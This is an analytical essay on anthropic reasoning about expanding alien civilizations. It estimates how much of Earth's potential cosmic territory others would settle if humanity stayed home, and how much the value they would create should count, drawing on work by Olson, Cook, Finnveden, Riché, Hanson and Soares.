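If civilizations expand, SIA also has an upper limit. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, works it out for an unknown birth rate α of expanding civilizations. A higher rate means more young civilizations, but it also means that less space is still free for them to arise in. The number that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to

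$$\alpha\,e^{-\alpha s v^3},$$

where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light and *s* is a constant that depends on the history of the universe up to today. This rises with α until $\alpha s v^3 = 1$, when about 37% of space is still empty, and then falls. Believers in SIA should therefore expect a universe that expanding civilizations have partly filled. Olson starts with equal probability for every order of magnitude of α, over as wide a range as one likes, and ends with an uncertainty of only about three orders of magnitude.

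The chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth is then $1-v^3$, and the expected number of visible ones is $1/v^3-1$. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the chance is 87.5% and the expected number is seven. At 90% of light speed, they are 27% and about 0.4. These forecasts don't take into account the results of any search of the sky. A thorough search that found nothing would be evidence against the slower speeds and the higher birth rates that go with them.

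Olson finds it suspicious that the answer depends so little on anything else, including the details of cosmology, when planets formed and the limits of the starting range. Critics of SIA make a similar complaint with the "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure of whichever theory has more observers that he keeps betting on it even when experiments count against it. Olson thinks SIA is the weakest point in his derivation.

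### One model, opposite answers

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* shows how much depends on these rules, because it applies all of them to the same model. It has eight uncertain parameters:

| Parameter | Range before any evidence (the "balanced" version) |
|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | 0 to 20, median 1 |
| Typical waiting time for a hard step | $10^9$ to $10^{29}$ years |
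| Total delay from easier steps | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years |
| Chance of passing one-off tests, such as having the right kind of planet | Up to 1, with no lower limit |
| Longest time that any planet stays habitable | 5 billion to 20 trillion years, median about 10 billion |
| Habitability of the early universe compared with today | $10^{-10}$ to 0.99 |
| Share of civilizations that go on to expand | 1% to 100%, weighted towards the top |
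| Expansion speed | 1% to 100% of light speed, median 50% |

Cook chose the balanced version to roughly match the 2018 distribution. It implies a median of about one civilization, expanding or not, per volume the size of the observable universe. An optimistic version assumes fewer hard steps, and a pessimistic version assumes more. He then updates on three facts: humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, their planet was about 4.5 billion years into its habitable life and had about another billion left, and they see no expanding civilization. In a second set of runs, he replaces the last fact with a weaker one, that Earth is not inside any civilization's territory.

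With the empty sky included, the weight on humans being alone in the observable universe comes out as follows:

| Approach | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

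The SIA and SSA figures are degrees of belief, while the ADT figures are decision weights, which measure how much of a choice's total stakes lies in worlds where humans are alone. A total utilitarian who gives those worlds a weight of 0.2% may still think it quite likely that humans are alone. He should nearly ignore that possibility when choosing, because many more civilizations make the same choice if the universe is crowded.

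Cook gets these weights by multiplying each world's original probability by the number of civilizations like ours that will expand, and by the territory each would get. For an average utilitarian, he also divides by the total territory of all expanding civilizations, which makes crowded worlds count for much less. Toy models of trade and conflict can reverse both results. If civilizations are very likely to fight over everything within reach, a total utilitarian should act as if there were no others. If they can trade on very good terms, an average utilitarian should act as if there were many.

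Lukas Finnveden's 2019 paper *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* had already reached the crowded answer for SIA and for total utilitarians using ADT, so the two crowded rows do not depend on the details of Cook's model. The SSA rows are more fragile, and only they conflict with Hanson's paper, which uses SSA without naming it.

### Does SSA support the grabby aliens argument?

Cook argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They estimate roughly three to eight hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long. They then call humans early by comparing them with civilizations on *all* planets, including those around red dwarfs.

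Considering only Earth-like planets throughout the argument removes most of the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Stars will largely stop forming, so nearly all civilizations on such planets will appear within the next 50 billion years, and humans are not especially early among them. Considering all planets throughout instead changes the estimate of the number of hard steps. If some planets stay habitable for trillions of years and there are many hard steps, hardly any civilizations should appear on planets as short-lived as Earth. Humans did, which is evidence that there are few hard steps or that planets around red dwarfs are uninhabitable. Cook concludes that many hard steps are incompatible with very long-lived planets, and Hanson's argument requires both.

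Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that he had already granted this, for a universe without a deadline, in his own paper. Earth's short life is strong evidence against long-lived planets only if civilizations have time to arise on them. Expanding civilizations cut that time short, which removes most of the evidence. A weaker effect remains because Earth-like planets make up a larger share of all planets if none live very long. Hanson estimates this effect at a factor of ten for each hundredfold cut in the longest planet lifetime.

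Hanson also objects to the starting assumptions of Cook's model. Its three versions have medians of zero, one and three hard steps, and the median for the longest habitable time is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5 trillion years. Because the model nearly excludes the combination of many hard steps and long habitable times from the start, its results cannot show that the evidence excludes it.

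This is a fair complaint about the main results, but Cook also ran the model with much wider assumptions. In one run, any number of hard steps from 1 to 30 is equally likely, and the longest-lived planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. SSA then gives a 59% chance that humans are alone, or 40% if the only evidence used is that Earth is outside alien territory. That run allows life to be far rarer than Hanson assumes, which raises both figures. Still, it suggests that under SSA the chance that expanding civilizations exist is roughly even, even for someone who accepts that planets around long-lived stars are habitable. For someone who doubts this, SSA suggests that humans are alone. Evidence about red dwarf planets would therefore matter a lot to someone who accepts SSA, but it would hardly change the answer under SIA.

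*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) challenges the same argument on different grounds. Hanson uses expanding civilizations to explain why humans live around a yellow sun when most civilizations should arise around red dwarfs. But if expanding civilizations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them. Humans don't, which looks at least as improbable as living around a yellow sun.

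The obvious answer is to count only civilizations that arose independently and have not expanded. Barta replies that one could just as well count only civilizations around yellow suns, which would make humans typical and leave nothing that aliens are needed to explain. Another answer is that expanding civilizations contain very few observers, perhaps because unconscious machines do the expanding. Barta finds this hard to believe of a civilization that fills whole galaxies, since even a tiny rate of reproduction would produce more observers than all the young civilizations combined.

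His objection works only under SSA, where it is a serious problem for the grabby aliens argument. Cook's 89% for the reference class of all observers shows the direction of its effect. Under SIA, members of expanding civilizations do not make humanity's position any less likely, because SIA depends on the number of observers like us and not on their share of all observers.

### SIA and the chance of ever expanding

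SIA makes neighbours likely, but it also has an unwelcome consequence for humanity. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) starts from the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless planets from producing civilizations that spread visibly through space. The filter may lie mostly in humanity's past, for instance at the origin of life, or mostly in its future.

Suppose that one civilization in some region expands. If the filter is early, perhaps only that civilization ever reached the human stage. If it is late, perhaps 1,000 did and 999 then failed. The sky looks equally empty in both cases, but the late filter produces 1,000 times as many civilizations in humanity's position. SIA favours the late filter by that factor, which reverses Sandberg and colleagues' reassuring conclusion that the improbable step is probably in the past.

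SIA is better known for cancelling a different doomsday argument, in which SSA implies that humanity will probably end soon because people alive today would otherwise be unusually early humans. *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* discusses why SIA does not cancel the filter version. Switching to SSA does not clearly avoid the filter version's conclusion either. The abstract of Grace's longer work, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), reports that all three principles she tested imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, although SSA gives different results with some parameters.

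An early objection, in *SIA won't doom you*, was that humans know roughly how old the galaxy is, while arguments about the filter depend on time. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, build the date into their model, and the pessimistic result survives. They let *q* be the chance that a civilization at the human stage goes on to expand. The empty space around Earth limits the birth rate of expanding civilizations, which is *q* times the birth rate of young ones. The lower *q* is, the more young civilizations fit under that limit. The same holds for the expansion speed *v*, because slow civilizations leave more room. If one begins very unsure how common young civilizations are, SIA changes the original probabilities as follows:

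$$P(q)\to\frac{P(q)}{q},\qquad P(v)\to\frac{P(v)}{v^3},$$

each rescaled to add up to one. Someone who began evenly split between a 10% and a 90% chance of ever expanding would end up 90% sure of the lower figure, and the average chance would fall from 50% to 18%. The effect on speed is stronger. Someone evenly split between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed would become 99.9% sure of the slower one.

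Olson and Ord show that a low *q* remains worrying, even though it might mean only that most civilizations choose permanent restraint, which would be much less alarming. If a civilization must first survive and then choose to expand, and one's uncertainties about these two steps are independent, SIA lowers the estimated probability of each. The original estimate of *q* would return only once a civilization had started to expand, when it would be too late to use it.

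The prediction about speed can be tested. Olson and Ord point to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars at 20% of light speed. If SIA is right, such projects should run into unexpected difficulties, and 20% should turn out to be close to the limit for any civilization. If much faster probes start to look practical, that would discredit both the prediction about speed and the same reasoning applied to extinction.

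There are two ways to keep SIA's crowded universe, or something like it, without the pessimism. One is to suppose that expanding civilizations run simulations of their own past. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* takes this approach, and Cook's formulas show why it works. If each expanding civilization simulates a fixed, large number of people in humanity's position, the number of such people grows in proportion to *q*, which cancels the division by *q*. This approach requires believing that one is probably in a simulation.

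The other way is to use ADT. A total utilitarian's choices matter most in civilizations that do expand, so the weights again include a factor of *q*, and the doomsday effect no longer affects decisions. In Cook's simulations, the world that best fits the observations under SIA has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per volume of the observable universe, and 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand. His example of a world that should carry great weight in a total utilitarian's decisions has about 150 expanding civilizations in the same volume, and 90% of civilizations expand.

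### What searches have excluded

A civilization that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as waste heat, which telescopes could detect as infrared light. The Ĝ survey looked for this in 100,000 galaxies in 2015. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found no galaxy in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a small subset in which the figure could be above 50%. The survey would have missed a civilization that used a fifth of its galaxy's starlight.

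Updating the 2018 distribution with the survey's results raises the chance that humans are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 54%. For this calculation, Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50% chance that such galaxy-wide engineering is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilization achieves it. Searches of nearby stars for radio signals change the probability that humans are alone by only a few percentage points, because telescopes could detect ordinary leakage like Earth's from no more than about 60 light years away. The largest change, to 85%, comes from the observation that nobody has settled Earth's part of the galaxy. That change depends on the assumption that humans would notice if somebody had.

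For the grabby aliens model, though, 100,000 galaxies is a small sample. If there is one expanding civilization per million galaxies, the expected number of birthplaces in the sample is only 0.1. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, the sample has the volume of a sphere about 220 million light years in radius, while they estimate that civilizations are typically billions of light years apart. The survey is good evidence against galaxy-wide engineering close to Earth, but it provides very little evidence about civilizations as far away as the model predicts.

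Searches also affect SIA's forecast of slow expansion. If a survey would notice a fraction *F* of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached Earth, and it finds none, Olson and Ord's reweighting of speeds becomes

$$P(v)\to\frac{P(v)}{v^3+F(1-v^3)}.$$

A perfect survey restores the original probabilities. For the person who was evenly split between 10% and 90% of light speed, a survey with *F* of one half would leave the slower speed at 63%, and one with *F* of a tenth would leave it at 88%. The estimate of *q* would not change. Olson and Ord do not give a value of *F* for existing astronomical data. The Ĝ survey alone would justify only a very small value, and the main uncertainty is whether astronomers looking for other things would have noticed a vast region of altered galaxies much further away.

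## How much of the space Earth forfeits would others settle?

If nothing ever spread from Earth, other civilizations would eventually settle some fraction of Earth's share, *S*. This is the recovery fraction, *f*. The loss from Earth's restraint is the remaining volume, $S(1-f)$, which would stay empty forever. In a more crowded universe, *S* is smaller and *f* is larger, but the two do not change at the same rate.

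### Neighbours on a line

Suppose that space is a line, with Earth at zero and one neighbour at distance *D* on each side. All three civilizations start at the same moment and travel at the same speed, and none of them can get further than a distance *L* from home. If Earth expands, it meets each neighbour halfway, so it gets *D*/2 on each side, or the full *L* if the neighbours are more than 2*L* away. If Earth stays home, each neighbour keeps coming. It gets all the way to Earth if *D* is at most *L*, and otherwise stops at a distance of *D* − *L* from Earth. The recovery fraction is therefore

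$$f=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D\le L,\\[2pt] \dfrac{2L}{D}-1 & \text{if } L<D<2L,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } D\ge 2L.\end{cases}$$

| Distance to each neighbour | Earth's share, as part of what it could reach | Recovery fraction | Part of Earth's reach that stays empty if Earth stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*L* | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| *L* | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25*L* | 62.5% | 0.6 | 25% |
| 1.5*L* | 75% | 1/3 | 50% |
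| 2*L* or more | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Between *L* and 2*L*, Earth's share only doubles, but the part that would stay empty forever if Earth gave it up rises from none of it to all of it. Below *L*, closer neighbours leave Earth a smaller territory, but they would settle all of it if Earth did not.

Real neighbours would not sit at equal distances. Suppose instead that they lie at random in three dimensions and again start together, and let *N* be the average number of them within reach of any given place. A place stays empty without Earth only if no neighbour can reach it, which has probability $e^{-N}$. Measuring *S* as a fraction of the volume within Earth's reach, one gets

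$$S=\frac{1-e^{-N}}{N},\qquad f=1-\frac{N}{e^{N}-1}.$$

| Neighbours within reach of a place (*N*) | Earth's share | Recovery fraction | Part of Earth's reach that stays empty without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 32% | 84% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.95% | 0.005% |

With one neighbour within reach on average, others would settle 63% of all space but only 42% of Earth's share. The places Earth would reach first tend to be far from anyone else, so others are less likely to reach them. An estimate of how much of the universe will eventually be settled therefore overestimates *f*.

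The grabby aliens model belongs at the crowded end of this table. Its civilizations are so close together that neighbours would settle practically all the space Earth forfeits. The answer is less obvious if we are unsure how crowded the universe is, because Earth has the most to lose when civilizations are sparse.

### Finnveden's simulation

The later a civilization sets out, the less space it can reach. Finnveden calculated in 2019 that a civilization that set out five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much volume as one leaving Earth now. One that sets out ten billion years from now could reach only 15% as much as one leaving now. A late neighbour may therefore fail to settle space that Earth forfeits, even if an earlier one would have settled it easily.

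Finnveden simulated the spread of civilizations through a region of about 400 billion galaxies, which includes every galaxy whose probes could ever meet probes from Earth. Following each galaxy would take too much computing, so about 100,000 random points each represent roughly four million galaxies. The simulation runs from the Big Bang until 60 billion years after it. The chance that a point produces an expanding civilization in a given time step depends on how many Earth-like planets formed about 4.5 billion years earlier. The civilization then spreads at 80% of the speed of light, and its probes regain that speed every 300 million years. The simulation leaves out any civilization that would have reached Earth by now.

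Each run gives the date, if any, at which another civilization first reaches each point. Finnveden compares this with the date at which probes leaving Earth today would arrive. If Earth's probes would arrive first, the point is part of Earth's share, and any civilization that would arrive later would settle it if Earth didn't. He did 500 runs for each of many possible densities of civilizations and averaged over the densities, using weights from the self-indication assumption (SIA) or, equivalently, from anthropic decision theory (ADT) for a total utilitarian.

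On average, Earth gets about 5% of the reachable universe. If Earth never settled its share, other civilizations would eventually settle 64% of it. The other 36%, about 1.7% of the reachable universe, would stay empty.

At the median density in this distribution, Earth reaches just 0.5% of the reachable universe first, and others would recover almost all of it. Earth's average share is ten times higher because less crowded universes, though less probable, give Earth far more space. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the universe is like the median case, and a 10% chance that Earth reaches 45% of the reachable universe first and others would recover 60% of that. Earth's average share is then about 5%, and others would recover about 64% of it, which is close to Finnveden's result.

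In that example, the average *f* to use in an expected-value calculation is 64%. The expected loss is the average of $S(1-f)$, so a universe in which Earth has a large share counts for more. Weighting each universe only by its probability would give 96%.

Finnveden also varied his assumptions:

| Assumption | Part of Earth's share that others would settle |
|---|---|
| Main version | 64% |
| Probes never regain lost speed | 51% |
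| Civilizations travel at half the speed of light and are visible from afar | 56% |
| Civilizations appear 2 to 4.55 billion years after their planet forms | 60% |
| Civilizations appear 4.55 to 8 billion years after their planet forms | 73% |
| Planets form early and civilizations appear quickly | 49% |
| Planets form late and civilizations appear slowly | 81% |

The answer depends most on when habitable planets formed. If they formed late, many civilizations are still to come and can fill a gap that Earth leaves. Before accounting for the astronomical evidence, Finnveden gives the late version about 7.5 times as much weight as the main version, and the main version about six times as much as the early one.

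The speed of travel makes no difference as long as probes keep regaining the speed they lose. If every civilization travels ten times as fast, the volume from which one could already have reached Earth is a thousand times as large. Since none has, civilizations must be about a thousand times rarer. But each can also reach a thousand times the volume, so the number of rivals for any given place stays the same.

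A newer and much simpler model shows the same scaling. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how often self-copying probes could arise without having overrun half the universe by today. If they travel at a tenth of light speed and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the limit is about once per million galaxies. Near the speed of light, it is about once per billion. These limits require only a rate, a speed and a starting date, so they do not depend on any theory of how life evolves. They are upper limits, so the true density could be far lower. Finnveden's density is near the limit because SIA favours crowded universes.

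In a later discussion, Finnveden said he had little confidence in his exact distribution of densities but thought the average recovery was probably between 30% and 95%. His main doubts included whether intergalactic travel is possible and whether life might have become common much more suddenly than his model allows, for example because gamma-ray bursts used to sterilize galaxies and have become rarer.

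### Two possible universes

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives two example worlds that show how widely Earth's share can vary. One has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per volume of the observable universe, and the other has about 150. In the more crowded world, civilizations travel at 80% of light speed and already control about 22% of space. A civilization from Earth would end up with 0.1% of the future light cone, which is everything that light leaving Earth now could ever reach, and 62% of the other civilizations would hold more space. Earth's territory would still almost certainly include all of Laniakea, the supercluster that contains the Milky Way and at least 100,000 other galaxies.

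In the sparser world, civilizations travel at 85% of light speed. Earth's descendants would get 31% of the future light cone, more space than about 80% of other civilizations. Light from a neighbour would typically not reach Earth for another 20 billion years, compared with 1.5 billion in the crowded world.

Probes slower than light cannot reach the whole light cone. Earth's share of the space its probes could reach is about 0.2% in the crowded world and 49% in the sparser one. Earth therefore has roughly 300 times as much territory at stake in the sparser world, although both worlds contain many rivals. A total utilitarian who uses ADT therefore gives the sparser world extra weight, so the recovery fraction in fairly sparse worlds affects the final answer more than the probability of those worlds would suggest.

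### Whether copies count

In 2025, Maxime Riché used Finnveden's and Cook's distributions to estimate recovery under different decision theories. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of every human decision-maker. Evidential decision theory counts what an act indicates as well as what it causes, and a person's choice indicates what all of these copies choose. Crowded universes contain more copies, at least up to the point where expanding civilizations leave too little room for them. Under this theory, then, more is at stake in a person's choice if the universe is crowded.

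| What counts | Finnveden's distribution | Cook's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only what one causes oneself, with no adjustment for one's own existence | At most about 1% | At most about 50% |
| All exact copies, counted equally | Probably a little over 64% | 90% |
| All exact copies, weighted by the space their descendants would control | 64% | 84% |

Riché derived the 84% from published graphs, first judging by eye that about 18% of Earth's share would stay empty, then measuring areas on the graph in pixels and getting 16%. An error of a few percentage points in this estimate is small compared with the gap between the rows. Weighting by territory gives more influence to sparse universes, where others would recover less. This explains the difference between 90% and 84%, as well as the difference between 96% and 64% in the example above.

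The figures in the top row are rough. They are the probabilities, before any adjustment for copies, that more than about three expanding civilizations would arise per reachable universe. This assumes that nothing is recovered in sparser universes, although in the random-neighbours model even one civilization within reach would recover 42%. On the other hand, the figures include no extra weight for universes where Earth's share is large, and adding it would lower them. Finnveden's distribution gives the much lower figure because he started from pessimistic assumptions about how often life begins, to show that his conclusion did not need optimistic ones.

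Riché describes this as a division between causal and evidential decision theory. But someone who counts only causal effects can still accept SIA, which makes crowded universes more probable, and so would also expect high recovery. The low figures apply to people who reject both SIA and the idea of choosing for one's copies. For them, giving up Earth's share probably means leaving most of it empty. Cook similarly argues, in discussing astronomical waste, that other civilizations with good values might use the space well, but that one cannot count on them under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), or as an average utilitarian using ADT.

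Even if others settle most of the space Earth forfeits, the loss is still large. If they settle 84% of Earth's share, the permanent loss is about a sixth of what it would be in an empty universe, and if they settle 90%, it is a tenth. Riché agreed that, on present estimates, all this does not lower the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. A larger reduction would require evidence that the universe is more crowded (for example, that intelligent life can arise around red dwarfs) or that another intelligent species would soon replace humans on Earth.

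### Burnt-out stars and a second species

Settled volume is an imperfect measure of usable resources, because stars burn fuel before anyone arrives to use it. On Riché's rough figures, other civilizations might arrive between zero and 40 billion years after Earth's probes would have. The longest delay would outlast stars like the sun, but not red dwarfs.

His best guess is that this waste reduces what others would recover by 6%, from 84% to 79%. He gives a 50% chance that a civilization's main resource would be dark energy, dark matter or loose gas, which hardly decay, and a 20% chance that a new species from Earth would arrive soon after humans would have. In the remaining 30% of cases, he assumes that a fifth of the value is lost. The 6% figure averages over sharply different views of the physics. Nobody knows how to get useful energy from dark energy. Loose hydrogen and helium are a more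 plausible fuel, and their total mass is about seven times that of the matter in stars. If only stars matter and a fifth of their value is lost, recovery falls from 84% to about 67%. It could fall further, because he assumes that orange dwarfs, which are a little smaller than the sun, burn for about 100 billion years, while Cook puts their lifetimes at 15 to 30 billion.

The waste from burnt-out stars is smallest where recovery is highest. On the line, if neighbours are close enough to recover everything, they arrive on average *D*/2*v* later than Earth would have, where *v* is their speed. With neighbours two billion light years away and travelling at 80% of light speed, the average delay is 1.25 billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. The delay is longest near Earth and falls to zero at what would have been the border. In three dimensions, more of the volume lies near the border,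 so the average delay is shorter. Burnt-out stars therefore make little difference in a crowded universe, while in a sparse one they reduce a recovery fraction that was already low.

A second intelligent species on Earth would instead increase the share of space recovered. If humans died out but complex life survived, another species might develop technology and expand in the billion years or so that Earth has left. On Ord's figures, a successor that took a billion years could still reach about 80% of the galaxies now within range. If the chance of such a successor were 20%, recovery would rise from Finnveden's 64% to about 70%, or from zero to 16% in an otherwise empty universe.

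A 20% chance may be far too high, though. If the evolution of human-level intelligence was a hard step, it is very unlikely to happen again within a billion years. The catastrophe might also leave no complex life from which it could evolve. And a second species matters mainly if humans go extinct. If humans survive and stay home for good, they still occupy Earth, and a species they allowed to develop technology could end the restraint they had chosen.

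### A pause costs almost nothing

The loss of reachable space is too small to be an argument against waiting. Cook calculates that if humanity expands at half the speed of light, starting 100 years later shrinks the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019%. The actual loss may be zero, because stars are clustered in galaxies and the thin outer shell that drops out of reach may contain no galaxies.

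Delay causes a second loss because rivals keep expanding while Earth waits. On the line, waiting for a time *t* moves each border towards Earth by *vt*/2, so Earth loses a fraction *vt*/*D* of its share. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light and Earth's neighbours are two billion light years away, a century's delay loses 0.0000025% of Earth's share. In three dimensions, the loss is about three times as large. The neighbours settle the space that Earth loses in this way.

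Permanent restraint leaves 16% of Earth's share empty under Cook's distribution and 36% under Finnveden's, if copies count. That loss is millions of times the loss from waiting a century. The recovery fraction therefore matters only if restraint is permanent or a pause has a real chance of becoming permanent.

### If the neighbours stay home too

These estimates all assume that other civilizations expand even if humanity decides not to. But if they face the same dangers and reason in the same way, they may also stay home. Suppose the nearest neighbours on the line are at 0.6*L*. They recover all of Earth's share if they expand. But if they also stay home, and the nearest civilizations that expand are at 1.2*L*, those civilizations stop 0.2*L* from Earth. Earth would have had 0.3*L* on each side, so others recover only a third of its share.

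In the random version, let *c* be the fraction of neighbours that stay home whenever Earth does. The recovery fraction becomes

$$f_c = 1-\frac{e^{cN}-1}{c\,(e^{N}-1)}.$$

| Neighbours within reach of a place (*N*) | All of them expand | Half stay home | Nine in ten stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 84% | 64% | 19% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 59% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 85% |

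In a crowded universe, other civilizations would settle the space Earth forfeits unless nearly all of them also stayed home, because a few expanding civilizations are enough to fill the gaps. In a sparse universe, a much smaller share staying home could leave that space unsettled.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who gets a high recovery fraction by counting the choices of copies. Riché's figure of 84% avoids the difficulty because it counts only exact copies, which are extremely far apart. Cook cites an estimate that the nearest copy of a given person is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away. If all of humanity's exact copies stayed home, each would have neighbours that are not copies and could still settle the space it left.

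The difficulty returns if human choices also indicate what merely similar civilizations will do. Riché thinks they probably do, and expects recovery to be higher than 84% in that case, because crowded universes would get still more weight. But some of those similar civilizations would be Earth's neighbours, and the more closely their choices match humanity's, the less of Earth's forfeited space they would settle. Which effect is larger depends on how many neighbours' choices are correlated with humanity's, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

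Under SIA, someone who treats humanity's restraint only as evidence that restraint is common has little reason to lower *f*. As in Olson and Ord's model, the empty space around Earth limits only the number of *expanding* civilizations. If most young civilizations stay home, SIA raises the estimate of how many young ones there are, and the expected number of expanding ones stays about the same. This reasoning does not apply to someone who thinks of the choice as being made for the neighbours too. For that person, the number of young civilizations is already fixed, so every neighbour that follows the same policy is one fewer to settle the space Earth leaves.

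## How much should the value that other civilizations create count?

A galaxy that other civilizations settle makes up for one that Earth gave up only if they use it well. Let *a* be the value per unit of space under other civilizations, the counterpart of *h* for a good human future. If others recover a fraction *f* of Earth's share *S*, restraint forfeits $S(h-fa)$ instead of $Sh$, so the part of the value that nobody makes up for is

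$$1-f\,\frac{a}{h}.$$

With Riché's recovery fraction of 84%, other civilizations make up for 84% of the loss if *a/h* is 1, but only 8.4% if it is 0.1. If *a* is negative, their arrival makes the loss worse. Finnveden's range for the recovery fraction *f* spans only a factor of about three, while guesses about *a/h* range from around 1 to below one in a thousand. The ratio therefore matters more than the recovery fraction to anyone who already expects there to be other civilizations.

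*h* is defined on the assumption that things went well on Earth, while *a* is an average over all other civilizations, including those that turned out badly, weighted by the space each one takes.

Very few people have tried to estimate *a*. Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that estimating it should be no harder than modelling how aliens spread, and that biologists already study which traits evolution would tend to produce anywhere. One reader objected that a future superintelligence could estimate it far better than we can. That is a good reason for a civilization that will build one to leave the problem for later, but a civilization considering permanent restraint has to decide without a superintelligence's help.

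### The argument from mediocrity

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Riché proposes that a civilization descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources as any other. He starts from the principle of mediocrity, which is that we should assume we are typical until we have evidence otherwise. He argues that nobody knows how the traits of a founding species affect what its descendants do billions of years later, so humanity's known peculiarities should barely change the forecast, even if aliens would think differently from us.

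Those peculiarities could also make a human future either better or worse than an alien one. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, and being conscious themselves, they may be more likely to fill space with conscious minds. But minds like ours might also suffer more in ways that we recognize as suffering, and people are probably biased in favour of their own species. Riché adds that few kinds of species may be able to settle space. A species probably has to dominate its planet, cooperate in large groups and master advanced technology first, and the pressures that produced cooperation on Earth, such as kinship, reciprocity and reputation, could operate elsewhere. Riché also quotes a 2023 comment by the philosopher William MacAskill, who said one could reasonably give a 90% chance that aliens would settle the systems humans would have settled, and expect their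 civilizations to have similar value.

Mediocrity is a sensible starting point for a quantity like Earth's mass, which is the same whoever measures it. It is less convincing for value, because people judge futures by values that humans happen to have. If a family judges a cooking contest by how close each dish comes to the grandmother's, her own dish is not a typical entry. Riché accepts that his hypothesis fails if only one's own precise values matter and humanity's successors carry them out. The good future that *h* describes meets the second condition by definition, so the argument depends on whether only one's own precise values matter.

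Even if humans are perfectly typical, *a* is below *h*, because mediocrity implies that *a* equals the average of the futures humans might begin, including the bad ones.

### Does expansion favour certain values?

The civilizations that take the most space may not be typical of civilizations in general. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Buhler argues that civilizations that prize expansion will end up with more territory than those that, say, object to polluting other worlds. Selection could also happen within a civilization. Hanson suggested in 1998 that settlers far out on an expanding frontier would come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", because any who cared about other things would fall behind. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization is much stronger than selection between civilizations, unless a civilization fixes its values early.

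But agents with other aims also have a reason to expand first and pursue those aims later. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that "Eudaimonians", who want as many people as possible to lead rich and happy lives, would spread nearly as fast as "Locusts", who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can build their happy societies after they have expanded. Buhler accepts that this could make selection weak for many values, although he thinks Shulman's argument can be challenged.

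Geometry supports Shulman when the competition is between civilizations. If two neighbouring civilizations start expanding at the same time, one at 80% of light speed and the other at 76%, the faster one gets 51% of the line between them. A small difference in eagerness to expand therefore hardly changes how much each one gets, especially if technology limits them to the same top speed. Selection between civilizations mainly removes values that forbid expansion altogether.

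The range of values found among expanding civilizations depends on how widely the motive to gather resources is shared. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) cites two philosophers who doubt that this motive is nearly universal. Sharadin (2025) finds no reason to acquire resources that applies to every goal, and Gallow (2024) finds only weak common tendencies among agents with randomly drawn preferences. If they are right, fewer kinds of agent would expand, and those that did would be less representative of agents in general.

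Selection may also favour cooperation. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that extra resources bring smaller and smaller gains, in research for example, so a civilization that already has plenty loses little by giving or trading some away. This would favour civilizations that cooperate over those that just take resources, but only among agents whose goals can be nearly satisfied, which excludes Locusts.

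Selection within civilizations would also affect humanity's descendants, so it lowers *a/h* only if the good human future has some way to escape it, such as an early agreement on which values to protect, and most civilizations lack one.

### Soares's forecasts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a far lower *a/h* in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He compares what different agents would do with the same region of space and calls his numbers very rough.

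| Who controls the space | How Soares rates the result | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with superintelligent AI that serves their considered values | The best of the four | Greater intelligence finds much better futures, and the aims are still human |
| Humans without superintelligence, if nobody conquers them | Worse by orders of magnitude, but probably good | They could do much of the same work slowly, as long as groups stay free to leave and start again |
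| A randomly chosen evolved species | Worse again by orders of magnitude, but much better than empty space | Evolution gives aliens some aims that people would recognize |
| A misaligned AI | Another large drop | Its aims come from a process unlike evolution and may be simple and repetitive |

If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100 at each step, *a/h* is at most one in 10,000. Soares says he is not confident about the step from humans to aliens. He expects such a large drop because people value many separate things. A society can have happiness without variety, or knowledge without friendship, and lack most of what people would want from it.

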